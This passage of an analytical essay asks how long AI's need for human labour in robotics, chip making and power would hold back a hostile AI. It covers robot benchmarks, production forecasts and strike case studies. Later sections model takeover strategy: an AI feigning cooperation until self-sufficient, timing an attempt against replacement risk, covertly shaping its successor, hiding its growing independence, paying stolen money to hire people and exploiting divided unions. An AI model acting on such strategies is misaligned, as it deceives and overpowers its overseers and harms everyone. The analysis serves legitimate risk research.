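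Forecasters have also become more optimistic about price. In October 2025 they gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026 the forecast on Metaculus was 74%.

### How well robots handled unfamiliar things in early 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the best results they could find for robots on 14 tasks. They concluded that the main obstacle to wider use is poor transfer, meaning that robots struggle with new objects, places and tasks unless they are extensively retrained. Most demonstrations show a robot doing a task that its makers trained it for, in a setting they chose.

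| Task | Robot's maker | Success rate | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving warehouse goods | Amazon, Boston Dynamics | Over 99%, from interviews | Many kinds of object, in places arranged for the robot |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | New places and some new items |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | 50 new items in a new home |
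| Folding harder items such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | As above |
| Sorting packages for an hour | Figure | 95% | None shown |
| Threading shoelaces | ByteDance | 83% | None shown |
| Using a key and similar challenges | Physical Intelligence | About 52% on average | None shown |

The success rates may not hold in new homes or with new objects. But Physical Intelligence has shown robots doing laundry and tidying in homes that were not in their training data. It trained its tidying robot on about 104 homes. In unfamiliar homes, the robot often needed more than one try, but it did nearly as well as a version trained on those homes.

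Robots can handle new objects more easily than they can learn new tasks. Rivière and Denain found no robot that could learn new recipes from a few demonstrations by building on its existing cooking skills. They placed furniture assembly at the earliest of their five stages of development. The closest attempt they found was a Berkeley robot that held one type of plank in position while a person drove the screws. Metaculus forecasters expect robots to progress from this to assembling the furniture themselves in less than four years.

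A success rate is also a poor measure of how long a robot can work alone, because the time between failures depends on the robot's speed too. If a robot handles n items an hour and fails on a fraction p of them, it fails about once every 1/(np) hours. DYNA's robot folded just over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about 35 an hour. At a failure rate of 0.6%, it spoiled one roughly every 4.7 hours. A warehouse robot handling 300 items an hour (an illustrative figure) would fail every 20 minutes at 99% reliability and every 3.3 hours at 99.9%.

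How often a failure needs human help matters more for machines that have to manage without people. A badly folded napkin doesn't stop the robot, and DYNA reported no human interventions during the 24-hour run. But one such run can't rule out frequent interventions. A robot that needed help every eight hours on average would still have a 5% chance of getting through a day without any (e^(−24/8)). Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for over six months, but people had to take remote control in many unusual situations.

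Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, which partly makes up for this. A robot that is five times slower and works every day does the equivalent of 28 human hours a week, or 70% of a 40-hour job, and one that is ten times slower does 35%.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks today's training methods will not produce dexterous humanoids, however much companies spend on them. His argument is roughly this:

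1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers first converted the raw data into a form that preserved what mattered. For speech, they could build on decades of work on telephone networks.
2. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch and force. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one class alone, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip.
3. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.
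4. Figure and Tesla are training their humanoids mainly on video, which leaves touch out.

He concludes that they are collecting the wrong data. He also suspects their robots are learning the wrong thing, a direct link from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Solving both problems would take more research, then years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, then more years to reach useful products.

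Brooks cites an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden as evidence of how much touch matters. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, but she did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still be worth using if it worked around the clock. But the woman could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, so the experiment doesn't show that vision alone is enough.

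Physical Intelligence has since provided a more direct test. Brooks's essay recommends a "humanoid Olympics" by his colleague Benjie Holson, a list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, as a way to see how far robots have to go. Physical Intelligence then attempted several of them, including unlocking a door with a key, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing." For most of the tasks it attempted, it collected less than nine hours of task-specific training data. The average success rate of about 52% is far too low for a power plant, but based on Brooks's argument we might have expected the robot to fail at the key completely. The test didn't show that the robot could open other locks, so it doesn't refute his point about generalization.

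Brooks also predicted, in March 2025, that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and he included the prediction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.

Even if Brooks is right about hands, the long timeline doesn't follow. He himself expects "many, many robots" with wheels and simple grippers or suction cups to be doing specialized jobs within 15 years. Warehouse robots already use these grippers and suction cups to handle thousands of kinds of objects. If equipment were redesigned to suit them, as Lee suggested, such robots might do most of the manual work in AI production without matching a human hand.

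### Is the limit software or hardware?

Cotra thinks today's humanoids need better AI more than better bodies. The remote-controlled manipulators that Binder cites give this view some support, because if a skilled person can do a job through a robot, the robot lacks only the software to do it on its own.

People can teach newer robots to fold towels by remote control, a task where a simple pinch is enough and an error of a centimeter or two is harmless. But Holson, quoted by Brooks, points out that the person controlling the robot usually feels no force at its wrists, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and has no sense of touch. He guesses that this control is precise to about 1 to 3 centimeters. A robot trained to copy these demonstrations can't do better than the person who gave them, so sensors and hands limit fine work as well as software.

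Better software can make up for some of this. Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers, and SkildAI has shown control software that adapts when a motor jams or a limb breaks off. Such adaptability could ease Lee's worry about repairs, because a robot that can limp to a workshop is easier to maintain than one that collapses in a tunnel. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier noted that others have suggested robots might also use sensors that people lack. Self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

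The two speakers in the Epoch AI conversation disagreed about how quickly enough robots could be built. One expected the control software to be solvable with the right data, and thought the slow part would be building enough machines to match billions of workers. The other wasn't convinced that this would be slow, because AI systems could try a huge number of cheaper robot designs in parallel, and companies would pay for the experiments if robots were worth a trillion dollars.

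### How many robots factories make now

Denain and Rivière asked how fast factories could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as possible. In their example, this surge in demand begins at the end of 2027. The last two columns give their estimates of the annual production rate by the end of 2030.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Clearly achievable | More ambitious |
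|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière warn that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots do little useful work. If the trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they consider this extrapolation very speculative. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more because customers use those for inspection and security.

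If humanoid robot output had kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 64,000 in 2026. There is no full-year total yet, but UBTech's annual target for its Liuzhou plant and Figure's peak rate, sustained all year, add up to nearly 19,000 robots. That is more than the world made in 2025, although neither number is a count of finished robots.

### Factories and gearboxes

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think that, with unlimited money, a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build. Elsewhere it would usually take two years or more, but companies could convert an existing car factory in six to ten months.

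They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factories, roughly 20 the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them 40,000 to 120,000. These are modest numbers for a large industry. They assume that a factory like RoboFab could reach 60% of its target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. At the top of RoboFab's current range, the same output would need about 1.4 billion square feet. The assumed output per square foot is still plausible, since car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot.

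The scarcest robot parts are high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 basic humanoids at six each, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, enough for the same number at four each. Torque sensors and precise encoders would run out next, at 1.25 million robots. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

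The real ceiling today is lower than 500,000, because other machines need reducers too. More dexterous hands would make robots more useful but lower the ceiling further. Tesla's current Optimus design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and robots that complex could need three or more times as many reducers. Tripling the number would cut the ceiling from 500,000 to about 170,000.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips, however, because they need accuracy to micrometers rather than nanometers, and no clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Chinese companies are driving much of this expansion, and forecasters on Metaculus expect them to supply about two-thirds of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030.

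### What a surge in demand could do

To estimate how much demand could speed up production, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilization, and then by a factor of 2.8. For Soviet tanks, the factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level. The increase was larger for synthetic rubber, which went from no growth to growing by a factor of 4.65 a year, and smaller for the small piloted drones used in Ukraine, whose growth factor rose by only about a fifth.

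They suppose that humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, with growth slowing to a doubling every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives 3.5, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.5. At those rates, production three years later would be about 9 million a year in the slower case and 34 million in the faster one, close to their rounded range of 10 to 30 million.

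They then lower this range because factories and reducers limit production. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of rapid growth, so only 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year seem clearly achievable by the end of 2030, though 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making more than 15 million a year would require unusual luck and probably simple hands.

The lower estimate is cautious in one respect, because production would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030 if it kept doubling every nine months from 200,000, even without a surge in demand. But that trend depends on buyers who currently have little practical use for humanoids, so it could easily slow if the robots don't become more capable.

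Brooks gives a reason to doubt that demand would surge so quickly. Even software, which costs almost nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread. Linux, a free operating system, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. But forecasters on Metaculus gave a 60% chance that some organization or government will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project could create demand before ordinary customers were ready.

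Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots. They expect that feedback to speed up production only after factories have made a large number of capable robots. Their estimates therefore can't rule out the scenario in *AI 2027*, where a superhuman AI directs the production of a million robots a month by the end of 2028. But they suggest that, without such an AI, making hundreds of millions of robots would take longer than the three years Sevilla and Edelman allowed. Davidson and Hadshar also expect years to pass between the first perfect humanoids and the first few million.

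### From yearly output to a working stock

If yearly output doubles every d years, the time it takes to grow from P to Q is

years = d × log₂(Q/P).

To go from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million, production would have to grow 625-fold, or double 9.3 times. That would take 4.6 years if output doubled every six months and 9.3 years if it doubled every twelve. Counting from the middle of 2025, output would reach 10 million in early 2030 or late 2034. At the faster pace, it would reach the ceiling of 500,000 set by today's reducer production after five doublings, around the end of 2027. The early date therefore also requires reducer production to grow about 20-fold in the following two years.

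The number of robots at work also depends on how long they last. If output is steady at P a year and each robot lasts T years, the working stock is PT. If output has been doubling every d years, most robots are new, and the stock is

S = (Pd / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/d)).

The table shows the stock when factories are making 10 million a year.

| Robot lifetime | Output steady | Output doubling every year |
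|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 million | 2.3 million |
| 1 year | 10 million | 7.2 million |
| 3 years | 30 million | 12.6 million |
| 10 years | 100 million | 14.4 million |

During rapid growth, making robots last ten years instead of three adds little to the stock, because few robots are more than three years old. Once output levels off, the longer life more than triples the stock. Lee's worry about durability therefore matters most after output levels off, or if robots wear out within months.

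A stock of 12.6 million robots would supply the millions of bodies Cotra has in mind. If each did 70% of a human job, they would replace about 8.8 million workers. Roughly 25 million people now work in electricity, chips and American data centers, but some of them do desk work that needs no robot, and robotic arms, vehicles and other machines could do part of the rest.

Lee's figure of 100 million robots would take longer to reach. If robots last three years and output doubles every year, factories would have to be making about 79 million a year. Starting from 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, they would reach that rate between late 2033 and late 2034. Starting from 1.5 to 3 million, they would reach it between late 2035 and late 2036. Across both cases, that is six to nine years after the surge in demand, somewhat faster than the 10 to 20 years Lee expects. Production at that rate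 would need nearly 160 times today's output of the scarcest reducers.

In the long timeline, this delay could be much shorter. Suppose that by 2045 factories had spent a decade making 10 million limited humanoids a year, for jobs such as moving boxes. If each lasted ten years, there would be about 100 million in use. If they lacked only better software, a single update could make them all capable of most manual work almost at once. If they lacked a sense of touch, companies would first have to build new hands for them.

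## How long would human leverage last under short and long robotics timelines?

The physical-barrier argument matters only while AI could turn against people but still needs their work. Let A be the date when AI could first plan and act against human interests on a large scale, and let S be the date when it becomes self-sufficient. If the argument is right, human leverage constrains a hostile AI for S − A years.

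AI's dependence on people protects them only between A, when AI could first turn against them, and S, when it could do without them. The length of that period depends on both dates. With S at 2076, Lee's median, it is 46 years if A is 2030 but only one year if A is 2075. If S comes before A, dependence never protects people.

A may not be a sharp date. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This suggests that the ability to act against humanity on a large scale could develop gradually, though the break-in was far from that. The cases below use forecasts of when AI will match people at cognitive work as a stand-in for A. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median for AGI and expected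 physical embodiment to be the main bottleneck after that.

We also can't find the likely gap by subtracting one median from another. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

| A | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2034 | 4 years |
| 2035 | 2060 | 25 years |
| 2050 | 2052 | 2 years |

The median for A is 2035 and the median for S is 2052, 17 years later, but the median gap between A and S is four years. The results below are therefore gaps in particular scenarios, not forecasts of the most likely gap.

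### Why S depends on A

Capable AI would speed up robotics and industry, so an early A tends to bring S forward. Suppose that when A arrives, self-sufficiency is still W years away at the old pace, and that AI then makes progress m times as fast. The gap is

S − A = W / m.

Suppose the total work is Lee's 50 years from 2026, and AI triples the pace after A. If A is 2031, 45 years of work remain, so the gap is 15 years and S is 2046. If A is 2046, 30 years remain, so the gap is ten years and S is 2056. Delaying A by 15 years shortens the gap by five years, because people keep improving robots in the meantime. But it also postpones S by ten years, so a shorter gap isn't necessarily bad if it comes from a later A.

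This example probably exaggerates the effect on Lee's own forecast, since his 50 years may already include some help from AI.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in physical industry to take off after AI research does, and to be slower. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Building a robot factory also takes longer than training a better model. These are good reasons to expect a gap, but two commenters on their work suggested it might be small. One thought superintelligent engineers would need less manufacturing experience than people do to reduce costs. The other pointed out that factories might already have made many capable machines that lacked only good software, as Tesla has with its cars.

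### The short case

We can divide the gap into three parts:

S − A = (R − A) + M + C.

R is the date when robots can do most manual work, M is the time it then takes to make enough of them, and C is any further time needed to automate chip making, including its tools and materials. For the short case, assume:

- A and R are both the start of 2030.
- Factories are making a million humanoids a year by then, and output doubles every 12 months.
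- Each robot lasts three years, and AI production needs 10 million of them.
- Chip making takes two more years, the length of TSMC's longest apprenticeships for technicians.

Factories have to make about 7.9 million robots a year to keep 10 million working. Output reaches that level after three doublings, at the start of 2033. The chip stage then moves S to the start of 2035, so the gap is five years. If output doubles every six months instead, M falls to 1.9 years and the gap falls to just under four years.

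The figure of a million robots a year roughly continues the growth that Denain and Rivière assume up to 2027. The two years for chips is a guess, and may be too short if AI has to build new fabs. Still, the total matches the about five years that Cotra allows between AI research supremacy and self-sufficiency. Binder also expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of AGI.

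The gap in *AI 2027* is shorter. By December 2027 its AI could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains influence by giving good advice and mostly following the rules. The AI attacks two and a half years later, in mid-2030. It may have stopped needing people's work before then, since it waits longer than necessary to make success more certain.

In the short case, people would have strong reasons to shorten the gap themselves. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Workers could be unusually well paid just before machines replaced them. Governments would also be in a hurry, because if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead makes four times as much as its rival. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of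 a rival's could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead in *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

A hostile AI might therefore only need to help people build what they already wanted. The barrier would delay it by a few years but not stop it, unless people used those years to make AI safe or to halt the automation.

### The long case

Lee's dates give a much longer gap. He wouldn't be surprised to see sufficiently intelligent AI within ten years. If A is the end of that period, 2036, and S is 2076, the gap is 40 years.

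He doesn't divide this period into stages, but one possible division is 20 years to develop a fully capable robot, 16 years to make enough of them, and four years for chips. Making enough robots would take 16 years if factories start at 1,000 a year in 2056, double their output every year, and 100 million working robots are needed. That is within the 10 to 20 years he allows between a prototype and mass deployment.

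Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance by 2046, which implies a more than 90% chance that a gap starting in 2036 would last at least ten years. If AI never becomes self-sufficient, which he also considers possible, the gap would never end.

He expects people and robots to remain complements during this time. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the essential tasks that people still perform are bottlenecks for everything machines do. If people do 2% of the work, each hour they work supports 50 hours of work in total, so a one-hour strike stops far more production than it would today. Each necessary worker's leverage could grow until machines learned the last task, and then disappear.

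On these dates, the physical-barrier argument implies that a hostile AI would need people for decades. But slow progress in robotics wouldn't guarantee this, because the AI might instead use the small self-replicating machines that Cotra considers possible. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's work suspected that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology in a few days with one laboratory. If an AI had a 20% chance of developing such machines within five years of A, the gap would have at least a 20% chance of being five years or less, however long humanoids took.

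### What changes the answer most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in each case.

| Input | Range | Gap in short case | Gap in long case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date robots become capable | 2030 to 2056 | 5 to 31 years | 14 to 40 years |
| Extra time for chips | 0 to 10 years | 3 to 13 years | 36 to 46 years |
| Robots needed | 10 million to 1 billion | 5 to 12 years | 37 to 44 years |
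| Time for output to double | 6 to 12 months | 4 to 5 years | 33 to 40 years |

The date when robots become capable matters most, mainly because forecasters disagree about it by decades. Needing a hundred times as many robots adds less than seven years, since output doubles every year. Whether AI needs millions or hundreds of millions of robots therefore matters less than it seemed to in the debate between Cotra and Lee, at least for the length of the gap.

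The chip stage is the largest source of uncertainty in the short case. If AI had to spend ten years relearning what toolmakers and fab engineers know, the gap would be 13 years even with millions of capable robots, and faster robot production would barely shorten it.

The starting level of production also matters. The long case begins with 1,000 robots a year, and the short case with a million. If factories in the long case were already making a million suitable robots a year in 2056, perhaps for simpler jobs, the gap would shrink by ten years.

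### If AI advances quickly but robots don't

The two cases leave out a future in which AI masters cognitive work soon but robots still work poorly. Suppose A is 2030 and human research alone would have produced capable robots in 2050. AI could do much of the remaining research faster, but someone or something would still have to build and test the robots. Engineers may have to run a motor for a long time to find out whether it lasts three years, even if harder use shortens the test.

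If a share q of the remaining 20 years is physical work that AI can't speed up, and the rest goes m times as fast, robots become capable after

20 × (q + (1 − q)/m) years.

With q at 25% and m at 20, this is 5.75 years. Adding the short case's three years for robot production and two for chips gives a gap of about 11 years. If half of the work is physical, the gap is between 15 and 16 years.

Even much faster thinking wouldn't change this much. In *AI 2027*, a century passes for the AI collective in six months, which makes m about 200. With q at 25%, that would bring capable robots forward by only eight months compared with an m of 20. Running experiments in parallel would help more, because it would reduce q.

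David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, seems to expect something like this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which he put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away, which implies a delay of 5 to 19 years. The earlier forecast is for people actually losing control, not just for AI becoming able to take it, so he may think that AI's dependence on human work won't keep people in control even during the delay.

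This mixed case is at least as plausible as the other two, because robots have progressed more slowly than language models and AI research is likely to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates. A long wait for capable robots on current trends doesn't necessarily mean a long gap, since the 20 years in this example fell to about six once AI did the research.

### Why a hostile AI might wait

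An AI that expected to become self-sufficient would have a good reason to cooperate until then. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to stop it preemptively, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If people trust the AI, it cooperates as long as it expects less from fighting than from peace. Once it expects at least as much from fighting, the model's only equilibrium is conflict.

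The AI's dependence on people helps keep Δ negative, because an AI that won a fight but lost its electricity would gain little. As S approaches, the AI would lose less if people refused to work, so Δ rises. The game doesn't include time, but an AI that could foresee this change would do better to cooperate now and fight later.

Waiting also has risks for the AI. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that training might change the AI's goals, or its developers might abandon it for another model. The post suggests that the AI would weigh how fast its goals decay against how fast its chance of success improves.

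Suppose an attempt would have a 5% chance of success at A, and that this rises steadily to 95% at S. If there is a chance h each year that the AI is gone or has different goals, its overall chance of succeeding by acting after t years is p(t) × (1 − h)^t, where p(t) is the chance that an attempt at that time succeeds. The best time to act depends on both h and the length of the gap:

| Gap | h | Best time to act | Overall chance |
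|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | After 4.2 years | 32% |
| 5 years | 2% | At S | 86% |
| 40 years | 20% | After 2.3 years | 6% |
| 40 years | 2% | At S | 42% |

If the gap is short, it makes sense for a hostile AI to wait, even if developers often replace their AI systems. If the gap is long, frequent replacement would push the AI to act early, when an attempt would have only about a 10% chance of success. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an AI might act without confidence in its plan if it knew a new version would soon replace it.

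A series of weak attempts could still be very dangerous. If ten AI systems each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. People would probably take more precautions after the first failure, which would lower this figure.

Replacing AI systems would also help less if each one could pass its goals on to its successor. In *AI 2027*, an AI secretly designs its successor to serve the older AI's interests instead of the company's. An AI that could do this reliably would have a low h and could wait for decades.

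The calculation assumes the AI reasons carefully about its own future. One commenter on the forum post doubted that the first systems capable of a takeover would do this, and expected some to act too early and others to wait too long. Another replied that any AI with a real chance of success would probably be quite rational. A third thought AI systems would have other ways to pursue their goals and wouldn't treat takeover as the obvious default.

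### Would a longer gap be safer?

A longer gap is probably safer, mainly because people could get more safety research done during it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests containing a potentially hostile AI while still benefiting from its work. Early systems that are not wildly superhuman could do a lot of research on oversight, interpreting what happens inside AI models, and alternative designs that are easier to control. Forty years would allow much more of this research than five, and more time to check the results.

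Time alone wouldn't show that the AI was safe. If a hostile AI that was waiting to act behaved exactly like a friendly one, ten years of good behavior would be no more reassuring than one year. In *AI 2027*, people's trust grows with every week that passes without treachery, even though the AI is planning to kill them.

Lo and Zhao suggest another way people could use the time, based on a model in which AI systems compete to multiply. Systems that share software and hardware can all fail together, and people decide which ones to restore. If people mostly restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems can do better in the long run, but this advantage disappears as AI learns to repair itself. In one example, there is a 2% chance of a shared failure in each generation, and helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%. The advantage is gone once AI's repair capacity reaches about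 a fifth of people's, however well people choose what to restore.

Rapid growth in the number of AI systems makes this worse, because people have to divide their repair work among more of them. If AI's repair capacity per system started at 5% of what people could provide, and the AI population doubled every year, that figure would reach 20% in two years, compared with 20 years if the population doubled every ten. The model may not describe companies well, since they design their AI deliberately, but it gives a reason to reward good behavior early in the gap.

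Bargaining with AI has a similar time limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that people and an AI could make a mutually beneficial deal, but that it would last only until the AI could take over. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses the theory of war to explain the problem. A side that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the weakening side may prefer to act while it still can. People might therefore try to shut AI down near the end of the gap, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its growing independence. If the gap were short, people would have only a few years to agree on whether to attempt a shutdown.

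Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that postponing a problem, for example by agreeing not to settle space yet, can give society time to use superintelligence to solve it. This works only if people can trust the AI that helps them, because advice from a hostile AI that is waiting to act would itself be dangerous.

Some threats would also arrive too early for a long gap to help. The same work warns that people could use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country before AI could take over by itself. Those people would control later, more powerful systems, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance. A ruler in that position could order workers to keep the power plants and fabs running, so AI's dependence on human labor would give most people very little leverage.

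## Could human leverage fail before machines can do without people?

Human leverage can last no longer than AI's need for human work, but it could end sooner. The physical-barrier argument is that people control AI because AI needs them, but history has many examples of people who had little control over those who needed them. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for most of their labor, but enslaved people had very little control over the owners because refusing to work was so dangerous.

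Cotra therefore warns against waiting for an AI population that is obviously self-sufficient before adopting measures to align and control AI.

### AI needs workers, not everyone's consent

Existential Risk Observatory illustrates this with the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or one for every 7,800 inhabitants. The Netherlands then surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. The ratio makes conquest look easier than it was, since the Dutch had already been losing for several days. But an occupier clearly doesn't need most people's consent to take control.

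In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra said it matters a lot for takeover scenarios whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people might be enough. She also thinks AI could use such people to finish building the infrastructure it needs, perhaps in secret.

Lee thought AI would need tens of millions of people even if it told each of them exactly what to do. He also pointed out that the work is scattered around the world. Together these are a good argument against the idea of a hidden colony of captive workers, at least for now. But the tens of millions don't all have to take AI's side. Most power and chip workers would probably keep going to work for their usual wages unless something made them stop, and a line worker who repairs a cable doesn't choose which customers get the electricity. AI might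 need active help from only a few thousand people, as long as everyone else kept doing their usual jobs.

AI could also pay people for active help. Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it might hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire them. At $50 an hour, 10,000 full-time workers would cost about $1 billion a year. Hiring 25 million would cost $2.5 trillion a year, far more than anyone could steal unnoticed.

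A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents pay people for physical tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes early offers of $100 to hold up a sign in public and requests to collect a package, and says the site is probably a gimmick. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, many people on the site ask for about $50 an hour. Some jobs attracted several applicants but nobody completed them, and people, rather than AI agents, often seemed to be setting up the tasks.

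RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, writes that the platform works but that its figures reveal a rather different reality. A profile takes only a few minutes to create, so the total is weak evidence of whether AI could manage a workforce. It does suggest that people willing to take an AI's money wouldn't be hard to find.

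### When almost anyone can do the job

Lee allows a decade or more between AI-directed human labor and full robot replacement. During that period, AI would still need people for physical work, but it would depend much less on any particular person.

Suppose a fab needs 1,000 technicians. The share of qualified people who must refuse before it runs short depends on how many could do the job:

| People able to do the job | Share who must refuse |
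|---|---|
| 2,000 | More than 50% |
| 10,000 | More than 90% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

A union could plausibly organize the first of these refusals, but hardly the last.

However, instructions through an earpiece can't replace physical practice. TSMC's apprenticeships for technicians last one to two years, and some of that time must go into building physical skill. People who repair high-voltage lines also need to be fit and comfortable with heights. AI direction would therefore widen the pool of possible workers more for some jobs than for others, and workers in the jobs that depend most on practice would keep their bargaining power longest.

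Davidson and Hadshar think that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to do it. No hostile AI would have to plan the change. People might lose much of their leverage while robots still worked poorly.

A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested banning robots that can do maintenance work, so that computers "still need us to maintain them". Such a ban could preserve the need for people, but it wouldn't stop AI from making each person replaceable.

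### Can workers refuse together?

The number of people who must refuse to work to stop AI depends on whether the remaining workers can keep it running. Suppose there are 20 groups of workers, and each refuses with probability p, independently of the others. If every group is essential, one refusal stops production, so the chance of a stoppage is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which is 88% when p is 10%. If any one group could keep AI running alone, all 20 have to refuse, and the chance of that is p²⁰, which is about 1% when p is 80%.

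Suppliers without competitors are close to the first case. Countries with data centers are closer to the second, because an AI with copies in many places could keep running after losing most of its copies.

Workers whose labor is essential can have power over the chip industry without knowing anything about chips. In June 2026, a strike by ready-mix concrete drivers disrupted work at major chip construction sites in South Korea (Chen 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). But delaying a new fab doesn't affect the chips already in data centers, so an AI that wasn't in a hurry to grow could wait out such a strike.

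The threatened strike at Samsung would have involved more than 48,000 workers, nearly 40% of the company's Korean workforce, according to *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company* (Liu and Seo, 2026). Memory chips were scarce, and the workers used that scarcity to win concessions. Hours before the strike was due to start, Samsung agreed to scrap its cap on bonuses and set aside 10.5% of a measure of profit for bonuses in its chip division.

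The state had also tried to limit what the unions could do. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) reports that a court ordered them to keep safety work at normal levels and prevent damage to materials. Each of the two main unions faced fines of about $72,000 a day for disobeying. Over 18 days, the fines would have totaled $2.6 million, or about $54 per striker, which might not have deterred many people. The larger threat was emergency arbitration, which would have banned the strike for 30 days. The prime minister said the government was considering every option, including arbitration.

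The economy's dependence on chips gave the workers leverage but also gave the government a reason to stop them from using it. The same would probably be true of workers who maintained AI that an economy relied on.

The Samsung dispute was about pay, so it is a limited guide to a refusal meant to stop AI. An AI that needed memory chips could have offered the bonuses too. The deal also divided the workers. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that about 18,000 people left the largest union because chip workers would receive up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff. The union lost its majority status, and *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) says this could fragment future negotiations. *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback* (Lee Gwang-young, 2026) reports that in September the union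 was still trying to win over staff in the non-memory chip divisions. An AI that wanted to weaken resistance could make unequal offers on purpose.

People sometimes strike for more than money. In September 1944, railway workers in the occupied Netherlands stopped work to help the Allied advance. Germany brought in its own railway staff to run the trains its army needed, and the occupation authorities blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. The blockade contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. The strike is strong evidence that people can refuse to work as a group, even at great risk, but the occupier could replace them and civilians suffered most of the harm.

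### Who would pay for switching AI off?

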